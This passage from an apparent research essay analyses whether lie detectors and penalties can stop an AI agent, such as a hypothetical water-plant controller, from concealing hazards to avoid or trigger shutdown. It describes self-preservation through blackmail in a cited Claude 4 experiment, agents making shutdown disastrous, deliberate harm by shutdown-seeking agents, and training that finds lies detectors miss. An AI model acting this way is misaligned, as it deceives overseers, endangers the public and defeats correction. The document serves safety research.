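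False positives give the operator a better reason to doubt a flag. Suppose a company runs the agent at many plants and collects 10,000 weekly reports. The agent conceals the presence of lead in 200 of them, and the other 9,800 are honest all-clears. One detector catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest reports, matching the Apollo probe's rates on role-played lies after Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold. Another catches 65% of lies and flags 35% of honest reports, one of many combinations that give the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65 on trained lies.

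| | Catches 73.2%, flags 1% | Catches 65%, flags 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 146 | 130 |
| Lies missed | 54 | 70 |
| Honest reports flagged | 98 | 3,430 |
| Share of flags that mark a lie | 60% | 4% |

The two detectors catch similar numbers of lies, but following up the weaker one's flags would be very expensive. With the stronger detector, 244 laboratory tests would find 146 weeks with lead, while the weaker one would need 3,560 tests to find 130. That is still better than chance, since 3,560 tests on randomly chosen weeks would find only about 71.

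If no laboratory can test for the hazard, the operator has to decide from the flags alone. Suppose again that running the agent is worth 1 to the town in a clean week and −100 in a week with lead, and that the operator stops it only in flagged weeks. With the stronger detector, the agent runs in 9,702 clean weeks and 54 weeks with lead, for a total of 9,702 − 5,400 = 4,302. With the weaker one, it runs in 6,370 clean weeks and 70 weeks with lead, for a total of 6,370 − 7,000 = −630. If the operator had only the weaker detector, the town would do better to keep the agent off altogether, so a vigilant operator could not justify running it.

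As a detector prevents more lies, each of its flags becomes less likely to be correct. If the agent concealed lead in only 20 of the 10,000 weeks, the stronger detector would flag about 15 lies and 100 honest reports, so only 13% of its flags would be correct. An operator who saw mostly mistaken flags might stop following them up, which would make lying attractive again.

A confirmed lie should also affect decisions beyond that week's. Cooney and colleagues note that a single dangerous action can look like a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas evidence that the model had a bad goal suggests that it will try again. An operator who confirms that the agent knowingly concealed lead also has a reason to recheck its earlier all-clears.

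### Steering the decision without a false report

An agent can influence shutdown while telling the truth. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat could have been sincere, in which case it contained no lie for a lie detector to flag.

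A shutdown-seeking agent that dissolved lead on purpose could also report it honestly. If the operator responds more reliably to serious hazards than to minor ones, the agent has a reason to do more damage. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge extreme versions of this problem. An AI with access to a bomb might destroy itself along with much of the population, and one that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world so that none survived. Conitzer suggests giving the AI a goal of shutting down quickly and with little effect on its surroundings, but notes that such a goal is hard to specify precisely.

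Elicitation could reveal that the agent had caused the contamination, if somebody asked. But even an operator who knew the whole truth would have to shut down an agent that was poisoning the town. This case is unusual because the right decision would still reward the agent for doing harm, since shutdown was its goal.

A shutdown-averse agent can do the opposite and make shutdown too harmful to choose. Carey and Everitt include their condition of caution to rule this out. They also examine a natural test of whether people are in control, called non-obstruction, which requires that people whose values changed would still do at least as well with the agent as by shutting it down. An agent that has made itself indispensable can pass, because the test compares its operation with a shutdown that the agent has made disastrous. Even if such an agent answered every question honestly, switching it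 off would still be disastrous.

People can become dependent on an agent even if it doesn't plan this. Conitzer describes an AI that wants to shut down but can't, and works so well in the meantime that people come to rely on it completely. Then it finds a way to switch itself off. Carey and Everitt suggest preserving the option of shutdown through training methods that favor actions with small or reversible effects. The town could also keep a trained crew and have it run the plant by hand for a day each month.

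### Correction without deterrence

Elicitation could limit the harm from a lie in two ways. It could correct the lie by letting the operator find out and act as they would have after an honest report. It could also deter the agent from lying by removing the benefit of doing so. A detector can be good at correcting lies and still deter almost none.

Suppose the detector catches each lie with probability t, never flags an honest report, and the operator treats a caught lie as the opposite, honest report. If the agent conceals lead, the chance of shutdown is then 0.1 when the detector misses the lie and 0.9 when it catches it. Overall, the agent keeps running with probability

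0.9 − 0.8t

Without a detector, the AI system keeps running in 90% of the weeks in which it conceals lead. With a detector and t at 0.65, the figure falls to 38%, and far less lead reaches the taps.

However, the agent's decision may not change at all. If shutdown is worth 0, an honest report of lead is worth 1 and concealment is worth 9 × (0.9 − 0.8t). At t = 0.65, concealment is worth 3.42, so the agent still conceals the lead. Honesty becomes the better choice only when t is above 7.1 / 7.2, or about 0.986. The detector has to be this good because an agent whose lie fails is almost as well off as if it had been honest. It usually gets shut down, as it would have been anyway, and it loses 1 point only if it keeps running.

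For an agent that places some other value c on shutdown, concealing lead pays when

c < (7.1 − 7.2t) / (0.8 × (1 − t))

and raising a false alarm in a clean week pays when

c > (8.1 − 7.2t) / (0.8 × (1 − t))

Between these limits, the agent reports honestly in both kinds of week.

| Catch rate, t | Chance that the agent keeps running after concealing lead | Honest range for c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8.875 to 10.125 |
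| 0.65 | 38% | 8.64 to 12.21 |
| 0.95 | 14% | 6.5 to 31.5 |
| 0.986 | 11% | About 0 to 90 |

The width of the range is 1.25 / (1 − t), so halving the share of lies that the detector misses (1 − t) doubles the width. Most of the extra width is at the top, so detection deters false alarms more easily than it deters concealment. This is because the agent usually keeps running and bears the penalty for lying after a caught false alarm, but not after caught concealment.

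The table holds only if lying has some disadvantage for the agent besides the risk of getting caught. Without one, the agent would lose nothing by trying to lie, so the honest range would still shrink to the single value 10 at every catch rate below 100%. A detector may therefore deter no lies unless developers add a penalty.

### Penalties for getting caught

Return to the agent for which shutdown is worth 0, with t at 0.65. Concealment is worth 3.42 and honesty 1, a difference of 2.42. A further penalty that applies to 65% of lies must therefore be larger than

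2.42 / 0.65 ≈ 3.7

This assumes the agent cares about the penalty even if the operator has shut it down. If the agent cares about the penalty only while running, the penalty takes effect in 6.5% of cases (0.65 × 0.1) and has to be larger than about 37.

The required penalty also grows with what the agent stands to lose. Thornley shows that more patient agents will accept greater losses to influence the shutdown button. Suppose a patient agent takes several months of future operation into account, so that running is worth 100 after an honest report and 99 after a lie. The penalty must then be larger than about 42, even if it always takes effect. An operator who doesn't know how far ahead the agent looks can't tell whether the penalty is large enough.

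If the operator always shuts the agent down after catching a lie, instead of 90% of the time, the shutdown-averse agent stops concealing lead once t is above about 0.877, instead of 0.986. The same rule rewards a shutdown-seeking agent for lying. For example, if the detector catches 95% of lies, an agent that values shutdown at 20 has a 95% chance of getting that reward by being caught in a lie.

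| Situation | Honest report | Lie, if the operator treats a caught lie as the opposite report | Lie, if the operator always shuts down a caught liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean week | 11 | 10.5 | 19.9 |
| Week with lead | 19 | 18.5 | 19.5 |

This agent does best by being honest if the operator only corrects its lies, but by lying every week if the operator punishes lies with shutdown. It even conceals real lead, because getting caught in a lie triggers shutdown more reliably than an honest report does.

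Goldstein and Robinson suggest slow shutdown as a way to make misbehavior less rewarding, and it might reduce this problem. But an operator who catches a lie may not know whether the agent wanted to avoid shutdown or trigger it, and the right response differs between the two. A penalty that both kinds of agent dislike, such as a lower score for the job, would be safer than one whose effect depends on whether the agent wants to be shut down.

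### Checking alarms as well as all-clears

Developers worried about concealment might run the detector only when the AI reports no hazard. A shutdown-seeking agent could then raise false alarms without risk of the detector catching it. But checking alarms is harder than it looks, because a mistake about an alarm can do far more damage than a mistake about a report of no hazard.

Suppose in the 10,000 weeks the agent honestly reports all 200 cases of lead and raises 200 false alarms. The stronger detector flags 146 of the false alarms and 2 of the honest reports. If the operator restarts the agent after every flag, the town gains 146 clean weeks of operation, worth 1 each, and suffers 2 weeks with lead, at −100 each, for a net loss of 54. Under the same policy, the weaker detector would give the town 130 clean weeks and 70 weeks with lead, for a net loss of 6,870.

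So a flag on an alarm should lead to a water test before anyone restarts the agent. If nobody can test for the hazard, the cautious choice is to keep the agent off, even though most of the stronger detector's flags are right. But the top of the honest range rises from 10.125 to 31.5 only if the operator treats caught false alarms as all-clears. An operator who never does this neither corrects nor deters false alarms. For hazards that nobody can check, elicitation of this quality would therefore offer some protection against concealment but very little against false alarms.

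### The objection to restraint

Soares and colleagues would object to the whole approach. They argue that penalizing deception gives an agent a reason to search for loopholes, and the same objection applies to detectors. They consider it a dangerous mistake to build a system that searches for ways to harm its developers, even if everyone expects the search to fail. In their view, developers should instead build an agent that never has an incentive to deceive them, because a smarter-than-human agent might get around limits that its designers thought were solid.

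Cundy and Gleave's experiment supports part of this objection. Undetected lies were still rewarded, and reinforcement learning found lies that the detector missed. It found them by trial and error during training, so the model did not need to plan the search.

The usual reply is that no safeguard has to work alone. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A lie that gets past the plant's detector might still show up in the dosing log or a random water sample. Under Cooney and colleagues' weak hope, the detector would likewise be one of several auditing tools.

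How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If each one catches 65% of lies and their misses are unrelated, four layers fall just short of the 0.986 needed to deter the agent that values shutdown at 0, and five exceed it. But if each also flags 35% of honest reports, the five together flag 88% of them. If each layer instead catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest reports, four are enough, and together they flag about 4% of honest reports.

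These figures are optimistic, since an agent that knows about the layers can choose a lie that passes all of them. Two probes trained on the same examples are also likely to miss the same lies. A probe, a laboratory and an engineer who reads the dosing log are less likely to do so, which makes them better layers. But nobody can assemble such a varied set for a hazard that only the agent understands.

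The reply therefore weakens, and the objection strengthens, as the agent becomes more capable and hazards leave fewer kinds of evidence, especially when only the agent can detect them. But the alternative to restraining the agent is to remove its incentive to avoid or trigger shutdown, and an operator who has to run an agent now has no proven way to do that. Soares and colleagues had no solution that met all their requirements for an agent without such incentives, and later proposals also have gaps.

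### Removing the incentive or detecting the lie

Removing the incentive to misreport has a major advantage over detection because it can work on hazards nobody can check. An agent that gains nothing by lying about lead also gains nothing by lying about an unknown by-product, whereas detection has to work again on each new kind of hazard.

However, removing the incentive to influence shutdown leaves every other motive for misreporting in place, such as protecting a cheap dosing schedule. A detector that read the agent's beliefs would also catch misreports made for those reasons.

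The approaches also have different drawbacks. Thorstad argues that making agents neutral about how long they run imposes a "safety tax" in lost performance. In one grid game, play ends after two moves unless the agent reaches a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect extra coins. An ordinary agent learns to head for the button. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. Detection doesn't make the agent worse at its job, but the town pays for laboratory tests and loses clean weeks to false positives.

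The two approaches work better together than alone. With a detector that catches 65% of lies, the agent that values shutdown at 0 will report lead only if the penalty exceeds 3.7. For a neutral agent with no other reason to lie, any penalty and any catch rate above zero are enough. Even a poor detector might then deter lies, though it would still correct few of those the agent told for other reasons.

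### Keeping detectors out of training

Catching an agent's lies during training can teach it that lying fails, but it can also teach it which lies succeed. If developers keep the detector out of training, the detector's results stay more trustworthy, but the agent learns nothing from them. The detector would then deter the agent only if the agent believed that the operator was checking and took this into account.

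One compromise is to use the detector only to accept or reject a finished agent. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that this differs from training against the detector, and that developers who detect a problem have options besides pausing or training it away. An agent that fails the test can't adjust its lies in response, and the developers can train a new one differently. The post acknowledges that the method works badly when few candidates are aligned with their developers' aims. If 1% are aligned, and aligned candidates are twice as likely to pass, a candidate that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. If half were aligned, the chance would be 67%.

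*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, argues against a single rule for how developers should use their many imperfect measures of whether a model is aligned. Some measures are more useful for training and others for evaluating the trained model. How well developers can evaluate the model depends on which measures they left out of training.

There is also evidence that training against a detector need not ruin it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained three models against probes that the researchers kept updating. Linear probes fitted from scratch afterwards still distinguished dishonest from honest examples with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, close to that for the original models. The training had not hidden dishonesty from simple probes, which critics of the practice had feared it would do.

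This is encouraging, but the new probes were trained on labeled examples of the same kind they were tested on. The plant's developers could refit a probe on pump failures and leaks after each round of training. But they would have no labeled cases of concealed lead, so they couldn't tell whether the agent's dishonesty about lead was still as easy to detect as its dishonesty about pumps.

Cundy and Gleave recommend extra monitoring that plays no part in training, to check whether a model has adapted to the detector. At the plant, developers could train the agent with one detector and hold back another that uses different evidence, such as the dosing log instead of activations. If the training detector flagged fewer reports over time while the reserve detector flagged as many as before, the agent would probably be learning to evade the training detector. Developers would need to compare the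 detectors separately on alarms and all-clears, because an agent could become more honest about one while getting better at lying about the other.
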